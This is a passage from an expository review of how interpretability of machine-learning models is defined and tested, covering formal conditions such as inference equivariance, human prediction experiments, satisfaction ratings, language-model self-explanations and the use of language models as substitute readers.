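Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, compare the user's outputs directly with the model's. They also use δ, but for the largest difference allowed between the two outputs. If a model estimates a borrower's risk of default at 12% and the underwriter estimates it at 10%, the model is interpretable to the underwriter on that file for any δ above two percentage points. The share of files that meet this condition is *u*.

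Two people can give the same answer for unrelated reasons, and this definition would treat them as understanding each other. Pan and Zhang therefore propose a stricter version in which every intermediate step of the model must closely match a step in the user's reasoning. They explain that nobody can run this test on a person, because there may be infinitely many ways to reach an answer and scientists know too little about them to write them down as formulas. For example, someone might recognise a handwritten 4 as two crossing strokes, as a stroke and a plus sign, or at a glance with no steps they could report. Pan and Zhang's practical alternative is to show a user the internal features of a neural network during training and keep those that the user finds meaningful. This does not test whether the user reasons in the same way as the model.

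Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a condition called *inference equivariance*. Suppose a model takes in two numbers for each loan application and returns 0 or 1. For the underwriter, the numbers answer the questions "Has this person missed payments?" and "Do they want more than four times their income?", and the outputs mean "approve" and "refuse". For the file (0, 1), there are two routes to an answer in the underwriter's terms:

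- **Run the model, then translate.** The model returns 1, which means "refuse".
- **Translate, then predict.** The underwriter reads the file as "no missed payments, but wants too large a loan" and uses a mental model of the system to predict what it will do.

Inference equivariance holds if the two routes give the same answer for every possible file. The underwriter may think the refusal is a mistake, as long as they can predict it. If the routes agree for only some files, Barbiero and colleagues call the model partially interpretable. They also argue that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a user who knows enough, though not every user can follow it.

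*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea that a model is interpretable if people can predict its results. The paper concludes that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, and adds three more, each addressing a problem that prediction leaves open. It calls all four conditions *symmetries*, a mathematical term for properties that stay the same when something else changes.

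| Condition | What it requires | Problem it addresses | For the underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user's mental model gives the same answers as the model | Informal definitions do not say exactly what to test | Predicts each approval and refusal |
| Information invariance | A shorter summary keeps everything in the input that matters for the output | There are too many possible inputs to check | Reads a few facts about the borrower instead of every bank transaction |
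| Concept-closure invariance | Each term covers the same cases for the user and the model | Some translations are wrong | Means the same applicants by "stable income" as the model does |
| Structural invariance | The model has a form that the user can reason with | Correct predictions do not show that the user knows how the model behaves | Gets a points score if adding up points is all they can do |

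The number of possible inputs grows exponentially. A model with *n* yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so 20 inputs give about a million. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Information invariance reduces the number of checks by replacing the input with a summary. If ten yes-or-no facts contain everything in the image that affects the output, there are only 1,024 combinations to check. But the number still grows exponentially with the length of the summary, and 40 facts would give more than a trillion combinations.

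Much of this difficulty comes from requiring certainty about every input. If an underwriter correctly predicted the model's output for 300 random files, one could be about 95% confident that they would be wrong on fewer than 1% of similar files. That would be enough for many purposes, though the sample could easily miss a rare and dangerous pattern. A summary lets the underwriter check only what the model concludes from "stable income", not how it decided from the bank statements that the income was stable.

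Concept-closure invariance deals with part of this weakness. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a set of terms together with the objects they describe. Translating "black" into the French "noir" is sound because both words cover the same objects, while translating it into "un" (one) is not. A model can give correct answers even if its labels don't match the user's meanings. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives the example of a model that labels its concepts in Latin and has two of the labels swapped. When given a picture of a zero, it activates "unum" (one) instead of "nulla" (zero), but still correctly answers that the number is even because its later steps compensate for the swap. Someone who looked only at the answers would not notice the error, and someone who read the labels would think the model had detected a one. Barbiero and colleagues say that ruling this out takes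 an extra step, in which developers align the model's concepts with the user's.

The example for structural invariance is a model that usually returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and usually returns 0 otherwise. A student who can only reason by adding up weighted inputs cannot represent this rule, because each input would have to count towards a 1 when it appears alone and against a 1 when both appear together. A researcher who can add a correction for when both inputs are 1 can represent the rule, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. However, the student also fails to predict the outputs, so the example doesn't show what structural invariance adds to inference equivariance. A better example would be someone who has memorised the four possible answers without noticing the rule, like the people in the earlier experiment who predicted an AI's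 decisions well but couldn't say what pattern it used.

These conditions exclude many of the explanations people now use. Feature attributions such as SHAP score the original inputs and do not guarantee a shorter summary, so Barbiero and colleagues disqualify them under information invariance. A decision tree that works on individual pixels fails concept-closure invariance, since a single pixel rarely means anything to a person. These exclusions follow from the definitions rather than from evidence that users do badly with these explanations.

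### Who describes the user

In a textbook, Murphy takes the view that interpretability depends too much on the user and the task for any universal definition to exist. Barbiero and colleagues cite this view and reply that three of their four conditions refer explicitly to a human user. This makes their definition general, but it leaves the difficult part, describing the user, to whoever applies it. In *Actionable Interpretability*, Barbiero and colleagues assume that we already know which kinds of model a user can reason about. A bank that wanted to apply the conditions would first have to find out whether its underwriters think in points, rules or similar cases. Pan and Zhang's reasons for doubting that anyone can write down human reasoning apply here too.

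*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) describes the user much more simply, using a single number, *k*, for cognitive capacity. An explanation is interpretable if its complexity, meaning the least information needed to specify it completely, is no greater than *k*. This definition makes it possible to prove general results, but it doesn't distinguish between a chemist and a loan officer with the same *k*, even though each might not understand an explanation written for the other.

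A later paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), describes the user in more detail, as a "bounded formal user" with a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. Its theory replaces the four conditions with three. The model must use each word as the user does, its outputs must depend only on concepts it shares with the user, and it must combine those concepts in ways the user can follow. The theory drops inference equivariance, the condition that directly concerned the user's predictions. Other starting assumptions would give other theories of interpretability, which the paper compares to the geometries that result from changing Euclid's postulates.

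Barbiero and colleagues regard interpretability as a formal property that researchers can check without a user study once somebody has chosen the assumptions. They accept that user studies could "in principle" disprove a claim that people can predict a model's behaviour. Their own experiments tested models. One checked whether three models that handle both images and text could order copies of a picture containing increasing amounts of red. The correct order was based on the amount of red in each copy, not on anyone's judgement of how red it looked. All three models made many mistakes, and two sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places.

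Another experiment shows that a model can satisfy one condition and still use too many concepts for a person to inspect. Steerling-8B is a language model built around labelled concepts, about 33,000 of which its developers supervised. Barbiero and colleagues measured how much its internal state could change while the concepts stayed fixed, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1. With about 500 active concepts, the score fell below 0.1, so those concepts accounted for nearly all of the internal state. But the researchers acknowledge that 500 concepts are hard for anyone to inspect. Cutting the number to 16 lowered the score to practically zero but made the model's predictions worse.

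Another problem with a definition that starts from the user's existing vocabulary is that a model may rely on a pattern the user has no word for. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that describing such patterns may require new words. They also warn that people who look for familiar patterns in a model risk projecting human concepts onto it, as when a label makes an arbitrary cluster look meaningful.

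None of the three papers by Barbiero's group tests whether models that meet the conditions are easier for people to understand. Dhurandhar and colleagues have slightly more evidence from people. Besides the engineer's case, they calculated δ from a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which 47 students used rules about symptoms to answer ten true-or-false questions about whether patients had a disease. Students were right 97% of the time with one format for the rules and 82% with another, which gives δ values of 0.06 and 0.36. In both calculations, the "before" error is the 50% expected from guessing, not a measurement of how the students did without the rules.

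## Testing comprehension: predictions, questions and self-ratings

The most direct way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its outputs. Researchers also ask people questions about how the model works, and many just ask people to rate their own understanding. The results can differ for the same person, so an explanation may look successful on one test and useless on another.

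### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers use two main prediction tests. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new case and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees a case and the model's output, then predicts what the output would be if part of the case changed. For example, an underwriter who knows that a model refused an applicant with two missed payments might predict whether it would refuse the same applicant with only one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, supplied the changes instead of asking people to think of them, which makes it easier to collect many answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this version of the test for language models.

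Either test can measure how much an explanation helps. Suppose an underwriter predicts a model's outputs for 20 files and gets 12 right, or 60%. The underwriter then studies some explanations, tries again and gets 15 right, or 75%. The score has risen by 15 percentage points, but the underwriter has also had more practice. To separate the two effects, researchers need a control group that does everything except see the explanations. If the control group's score rises from 60% to 70%, practice accounts for 10 points and the explanations for the other 5:

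(75 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 5

Twenty files are also too few for a reliable result. Someone who can predict 60% of a model's outputs in the long run will often get 10 or 14 right out of 20 by luck, so researchers combine answers from many people.

Taking part in an experiment can itself teach people about a model. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that test procedures push participants to explain the system to themselves, and they recommend that researchers report their control conditions in full.

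Practice can have a large effect, as an experiment by Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) shows. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, they asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim their Social Security pensions. The correct answers came from an online calculator, so participants were learning to match a calculator and not a machine-learning model. Everyone saw the correct ages after each of ten practice scenarios. One third of the participants also received useful explanations, such as that people who expect to live long should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third received empty explanations that only restated the task, and the rest received none.

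The group with useful explanations misjudged ages by an average of 2.95 years in practice and 2.52 years in the test that followed, an improvement of 0.43 years. The group without explanations improved nearly as much, from 3.23 to 2.87 years. Comparing the groups' test scores is fairer than comparing their improvement, because the first group was already reading explanations during practice. The test scores differed by 0.35 years, which was not statistically significant. The group with useful explanations did earn significantly larger bonuses, which depended on getting close to the right age.

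### How people can score well without understanding

An explanation can give away the answer to a prediction test. A LIME explanation, for example, may include the model's estimated probability for the case, so anyone tested on that same case can read the answer from the explanation. Hase and Bansal identify three earlier studies that tested people on the cases they had just seen explained. In their own forward test, they explained one set of cases and tested people on another. The problem is smaller in a counterfactual test, because people see an explanation of the original case and then predict the model's output for a changed version of it.

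People can also do well by ignoring the model and giving the answer they believe to be true. If a model is right 83% of the time, someone who always knows the truth will match 83% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases on which the model was right and wrong, which brings this person's score down to 50%. In the counterfactual test, they made sure about half the changes altered the output, so always answering "no change" would also score about 50%.

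People also had to answer every question. If an explanation applied to only a few cases and people could skip the rest, it would look better than it is.

### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the two models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

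In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. They could not look at the examples while predicting, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how changes to a set of cases would affect the model's outputs, first without explanations and then with them.

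The researchers compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. *Anchor* gives a rule that is usually enough to produce the model's output. *Decision boundary* shows a series of small edits that leads to the opposite output. *Prototype* compares the case to a typical example, and *composite* combines the other four. The table shows how many percentage points students gained or lost after seeing each kind. The same answers appear twice, grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

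| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Average score before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

Of these changes, only LIME's on the income data and prototype's in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain. LIME's true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points, and with twenty comparisons, we would expect about one to look significant by chance. The results are also not strong evidence that the other explanations fail, because most of the ranges are wide enough to include a useful gain.

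Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but they had no control group that repeated the test without seeing explanations. Practice probably didn't add much, because several groups barely improved or got worse on their second attempt.

One of the film reviews shows why a correct explanation may not help people predict a model's output. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. When the researchers changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary" and "human" to "devoid", the output became negative. Only 7 of 13 students predicted this after seeing an explanation. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive output, but students couldn't infer from this what the model would output without the word. No reviewer would write the altered sentence, either, and many of the other altered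 reviews were just as unnatural. Hase and Bansal still consider such sentences worth testing because a model will produce some output for them.

Later results with language models are similarly modest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict a model's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without the model's explanations and 63.4% with them. Some researchers now use language models in place of human volunteers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict answers without using the explanation.

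### What makes an explanation slow to use

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that new concepts in an explanation slow people down more than extra length does. They recruited 900 online workers for six experiments and analysed the results of 367. Most of those they left out had failed the practice questions.

Participants used sets of rules to work out which meals or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. One rule might recommend vegetables and grains for a calm alien, and another might recommend dairy for one that is grumpy when it rains. With the rules on the screen throughout, participants chose a recommendation, checked one that the system had supposedly made, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

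The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of new concepts and how often the same terms appeared. A concept was a combination of conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy or calm", that appeared in several rules. Each extra concept added about 6 seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each extra line added about 1 second. Repeating terms had no statistically significant effect.

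People were also about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination every time than when they gave it a name and defined it separately. In explanations built from named concepts, a name such as "stable income" saves time if an underwriter already knows what it covers, but a new name means another definition to look up. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, in which case a better layout might help.

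None of these variations had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they think any extra difficulty showed up as extra time. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which removed many of the people most likely to make mistakes. Participants did make more mistakes when judging the effect of a change than when choosing a recommendation, and they took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer. A score of 80% on a counterfactual test may therefore reflect better understanding than 80% on a forward test.

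The researchers wrote the rules themselves to control their complexity, so the experiments show how well people can use an explanation but not whether it matches a real model.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's outputs should, one might think, also be good at noticing when those outputs are wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The simplest version of the model used two facts about each apartment:

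price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight facts, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the formula, and others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference in people's answers about those apartments came from how the model was presented.

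In the first experiment, 1,250 people began with ten training apartments. For each new apartment, those who had a model guessed what price it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. People who saw the two-part formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, while those who saw the eight-part formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

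The researchers then added an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too much because the model adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who saw a formula had the information needed to notice this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see one. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices more typical of the whole US.

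A possible reason is that people who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. They predicted a lower price than the model gave, and these low predictions were still on the screen when they made their own estimates. Their misunderstanding of the model, which a simulatability test would have counted only as an error, may therefore have helped them price the apartment.

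The third experiment changed the order of the tasks. A thousand people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its outputs. This time, seeing the formula did not significantly affect how well people corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth experiment, 800 people saw either the two-part formula or no formula, and nobody had to predict the model's price. The people with the formula again stayed closer to the inflated prices, but there was no significant difference between the groups when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

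Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The results fit this explanation, and they show that a good score on a prediction test doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a model's mistakes. But the effect disappeared in two different conditions, so we can't conclude that transparency generally makes people worse at noticing errors. The participants were also members of the public working with one kind of model, and an estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms immediately.

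### Asking people how a model works

People who predict a model's outputs well may still be unable to describe how it produces them. Researchers can test this understanding with a *comprehension quiz*. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants predicted an AI's outputs and then rated how relevant three features were to its decisions: the colour of a document's parchment, its word count and the year of its creation. Such a quiz is quick to mark and can reveal a specific mistake, such as believing that the model uses colour when it doesn't. But because it lists the possible answers, a person who would never have thought of word count may recognise it as a likely choice.

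Quizzes can also be too easy to reveal much. Before the house-price experiments, participants had to say how many of the eight facts about each apartment the model used. This confirmed that they had read the instructions, but someone could answer correctly without knowing how the model combined those facts.

More open methods try to uncover a person's *mental model*, which is their own idea of how the system works. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, list many ways to do this, including these:

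| Technique | What the user does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Describes their reasoning while doing a task | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Diagramming | Draws the parts of the system and how they are related | Drawing takes time |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the description or diagram closest to their own view | People overestimate how well they understand |
| Finding planted errors | Looks for mistakes in an explanation | Researchers have to put the mistakes in |
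| Card sorting | Groups related concepts | The groups reveal little about processes |

Researchers can score an open answer by breaking it into separate claims and comparing these with an expert's. In Hoffman and colleagues' example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains six claims, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A driver whose explanation includes three of the six would score 50% for completeness. False beliefs would not lower this score, so researchers need to count errors separately. The method also requires an expert who knows how the system works, who is easier to find for cruise control than for a large neural network.

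Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because the results often disagree. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people to rate their confidence in each prediction and explain their reasons. Mueller and colleagues also recommend combining prediction tests with interviews. Interviews take much more work, but Hoffman and colleagues think 10 to 12 participants may be enough for this part of a study. If the quality of these participants' mental models matches their performance, later studies could measure performance alone.

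### Feeling that one understands

Questionnaires are much cheaper than interviews. Hoffman and colleagues developed a scale to measure *explanation satisfaction*, which they define as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Users say how strongly they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail."

The researchers tested the scale in two ways. First, 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI mostly agreed that its statements were essential or useful for measuring satisfaction. Then eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology. The good ones scored an average of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations also contained irrelevant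 details and false statements, which made them easy to tell from the good ones. The test did not measure whether people learned more from the explanations they found satisfying.

Shymanski and colleagues compared useful explanations with empty ones that were fluent and true but contained nothing new, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. People were equally satisfied with the assistants that gave each kind, even though the useful explanations led to significantly better test results. A developer relying on the satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to prefer the useful version.

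Hase and Bansal found no clear relationship between ratings and performance either. Students in their study rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between a 2.9-point fall and a 5.2-point rise in the chance of a correct prediction. Composite explanations were among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve predictions on either kind of data.

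Ratings do seem to measure how easy an explanation is to use. Participants in the alien experiments gave worse ratings to rules with more lines or more new concepts, and also took longer to use them. Lage and colleagues note that online workers may prefer quick tasks because these pay more per hour. In the pension experiment, people who did better on the test also felt better prepared by the practice. They gave these ratings after seeing their results, so they may have been judging their scores more than the practice.

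People also tend to think they understand complex systems better than they do, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Hoffman and colleagues, citing Rozenblit and Keil among others, report that asking people to explain a system in their own words can correct the illusion. Shymanski and colleagues describe a similar result for AI from Chromik and colleagues. After reading explanations of individual outputs, people overestimated how well they understood the system, especially if they lacked expertise in the subject. They lowered their self-ratings after taking a test.

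After Hong and Roth's volunteers read a language model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. The gain in accuracy seems to justify only a much smaller rise in confidence. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because a detail in the explanation sounded convincing.

Suh and colleagues cite evidence that even experts can be very overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped to develop. This is a problem for developers who consult a few experts while designing a system and then treat those experts' approval as proof that others will understand it.

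### How many papers test explanations with people

Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers and found 253 that seemed to involve testing explanations with people. They then checked these by hand and excluded 16 that were off topic and 109 that had not run such tests, which left 128. Among the 109, some authors argued that a model explainable by design needed no test. Others had compared their model's outputs with labels that people had written earlier, which doesn't show whether anyone understands the explanations.

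The search required "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "user study" or "participants", which are common terms in this research. The abstract of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' paper mentions 3,800 participants but contains none of the required phrases, so the search would have missed one of the largest experiments in the field. The search also left out workshop papers and papers not in English. The total of 18,254 includes papers that had no new explanation to test, such as philosophical arguments.

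Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten human tests, the share of papers with one would rise only from 0.7% to 7%. They could have missed more than that, since Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five, from a much smaller set of papers, is almost thirty times as high as 0.7%.

Thirteen of the 128 papers don't report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many used students to test systems meant for professionals such as doctors or pilots. Suh and colleagues also found that many evaluations consisted of asking people whether they thought a system was explainable, or whether they preferred its explanations to an obviously worse alternative.

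## Language models as explainers and as substitute readers

Language models have changed tests of understanding in two ways. A language model can explain its own output in words, so researchers need to check whether the explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do next. A language model can also take a prediction test in a person's place, which lets researchers compare many kinds of explanation without recruiting volunteers.

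### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Suppose a language model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant's income is too low to support the debt. A reader would expect it to also refuse an applicant with the same debt and a lower income. If the model approves the second applicant, the explanation has misled the reader, however sensible it sounded. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used this idea to build a counterfactual simulation test, with language models writing the altered questions. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, they found that models' explanations do not consistently hold when the input changes.

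Chen and colleagues ran their test only with explanations, so they couldn't tell how well people would have predicted without them. Hong and Roth therefore ran theirs in two phases, first without explanations and then with them. They used StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each answered the questions and produced two kinds of explanation, a *chain of thought*, which is step-by-step reasoning given before the answer, and a justification given after it.

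The researchers altered the questions in seven ways. Language models wrote three sets of alterations freely, and the other four followed fixed patterns, such as replacing "all" with "some". The 28 volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations and predicted its answers to altered versions of 50 of the original questions.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
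|---|---|---|
| Different quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Added context (the pet is "a large wild tiger") | 76% | 82% |
| Different term ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Different premise (France has a president, not a king) | 36% | 40% |

Each row covers 100 questions. Some of the overall gain of two percentage points could come from practice, because the phase with explanations always came second. The result also varies with who writes the questions. A developer who used only added context would report a gain of six points, and one who used only GPT-3.5's questions would report a loss, though with 100 answers each, either result could be due to chance.

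When the premise changed, volunteers did worse than chance at predicting the model's answers, even with an explanation. Their written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation applied only "if all conditions align". The new question changed a condition, so the volunteer was unsure whether the model would still say that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800.

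The form of the explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found that step-by-step reasoning helped much more than feature attributions put into words in predicting the model's behavior. Neither result shows that the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. Hong and Roth say that an explanation can improve predictions even if it doesn't describe that process.

### Replacing the person with a language model

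Poché and colleagues introduced an automated version of the prediction test, called ConSim, in 2025. Suppose researchers want to explain a classifier that reads short biographies and labels each person a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. They give a language model (the *simulator*) a description of the task and 20 biographies, along with the classifier's outputs and some explanations. The simulator then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new biographies, this time without explanations. Its score is the share of its predictions that match the classifier's.

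The researchers repeat the test without explanations and attribute any difference between the two scores to the explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's tests with students, the classifier is wrong on about half of the chosen cases, so a simulator can't score well just by giving the true answers.

The main attraction of using language models as substitute readers is scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which repeated and extended this work in 2026, compared each pair of techniques for finding internal features in 600 matched settings, with about 100 predictions per setting, whereas Hase and Bansal had 32 students. A simulator can also start afresh with every prompt, so practice in one condition doesn't carry over to the next. The results are fairly stable too. With a different simulator and different classifiers, the 2026 experiments produced roughly the same ranking of techniques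 as the original study.

Stable scores are useful only if they are informative about human readers. Citing earlier studies in which language models' judgements agreed closely with people's, Hong and Roth used two language models as judges in their own test. Explanations improved the predictions of both the models and the human volunteers, but the models improved much more. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, compared with two for the volunteers.

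These figures are not fully comparable, because the judges read explanations from all three models and the volunteers read only GPT-4's. The judges could also decline to guess. Before seeing explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on the yes-or-no questions with added context. Random guessing would score about 50%, which suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

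On the questions that volunteers also answered, the language model's prediction matched the volunteer's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. If both had tossed coins, they would have agreed about half the time. The language model was therefore a poor guide to what a particular person would predict, and the two did not agree more often when they read the same explanation.

Explanations also helped people and each judge most on different kinds of questions. The weaker judge usually gained most when a term changed, and the stronger judge often gained most when a quantity changed. People gained most when the question had added context. The stronger judge had little left to gain on those questions because it already scored 62.7% without an explanation.

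Explanations had one clear effect on the judges. Without them, judges often predicted that the model would repeat its original answer. When that answer was wrong, GPT-4's explanations reduced the rate of such predictions by 20 to 30 points on questions written by language models, but usually by less than 10 points on questions that followed set patterns.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

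A simulator that can already do the classifier's task may gain little from an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* presents evidence that this often happens. Its experiments covered six datasets and three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, written reasons, and lists of words that describe a classifier's internal features. The main simulator was a version of Qwen, and the researchers repeated the central comparison with three other simulators.

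In one condition, the simulator saw only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. If the classifier got 50 of 100 texts right, a simulator that matched it on all 50 would still need to match 20 of the classifier's 50 mistakes to reach 0.7. The simulator must have made the same mistakes independently. Some texts may mislead both, such as the biography of a surgeon who also treats teeth.

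Explanations added little. Feature attributions and internal features raised the main simulator's average score by a statistically significant amount, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. In many cases the simulator gave the same prediction regardless of what it had read. On IMDB film reviews, simulators identified the true sentiment almost 100% of the time in every condition, even though their task was to predict the output of a classifier that was wrong on half of the reviews.

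The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to the simulator's score either. For the classifier of medical biographies, one technique associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as words that counted against "dentist". The second list contains some information, but a person would probably find the first far more helpful. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with both techniques.

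The gains may be so small because the explanations contain little information that the simulator lacks, or because the simulator fails to use what they contain. The researchers favour the second reason, which they call a *shortcut hypothesis*, because the pattern recurred with three kinds of explanation and three of the four simulators. The fourth, a small version of Llama, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that simulators ignore the explanations. All four simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and worked without a reasoning step, so larger models might make better use of the explanations.

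Explanations also seem to help more when the task is harder. They helped most on a dataset of online comments whose classes included anger, annoyance and neutral, which are hard to tell apart. The simulator did worse there without explanations, so it had more room to improve. A developer who tests explanations only on an easy, well-known task could therefore conclude that they are all equally useless.

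### Hidden labels and other controls

Hiding the class names is one way to block the shortcut. In ConSim's anonymous version, "dentist" might become "Class 0", so the simulator can work out what each label means only from the examples and explanations. Differences between techniques were much larger in this version, which might suggest that the test was now measuring the quality of the explanations.

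To check this, the researchers invented an explanation that just named the class, so the explanation for "Class 0" was "dentist". It was useless as an account of the classifier, but it beat every real technique they tested. Once the simulator knew what the labels meant, it could go back to solving the task on its own. Deleting class names from the explanations wouldn't completely solve the problem, since a word like "dentistry" also gives the answer away.

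*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including this empty explanation in every anonymous test, because a technique that scores no better than the empty explanation has not been shown to convey anything beyond the class names. It also recommends choosing extra cases where the classifier is wrong, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and reporting results separately for several simulators. Instructions alone are not enough, since the simulator's scores generally fell when the researchers told it to reproduce the classifier's outputs even where it would disagree.

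The substitute reader can also be a model with no prior knowledge. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch to translate German, French and Arabic into English. They incorporated feature attributions from a larger translation model into the small network's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each word affects the processing of the others, and measured how much each kind of attribution improved the small network's translations. Attributions based on the larger model's attention were among the most helpful.

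An untrained network has no prior knowledge of the task, but the attributions can still reveal part of the answer. In one set of experiments, Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated the attributions from the correct translation, which the small network had to produce. They therefore use the scores only to compare kinds of attribution. They also found that the most helpful attributions were those that another network of the same type could most easily learn to reproduce, so the ranking may reflect what suits such networks and might not hold for people.

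A simulator's score is a proxy for human understanding, and the 60% match with volunteers falls well short of the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim want for such proxies. Simulators may still help reject weak explanations before a human study, if the test includes the controls above.

### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers have used the same approach on a much larger scale to label the parts of a language model. A *neuron* is one of the simple units in a neural network, and its *activation* is the number it produces for each piece of text. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described an attempt to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The procedure has three steps:

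1. GPT-4 sees text on which the neuron was active and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A simulator reads only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each word.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations and give the description a score.

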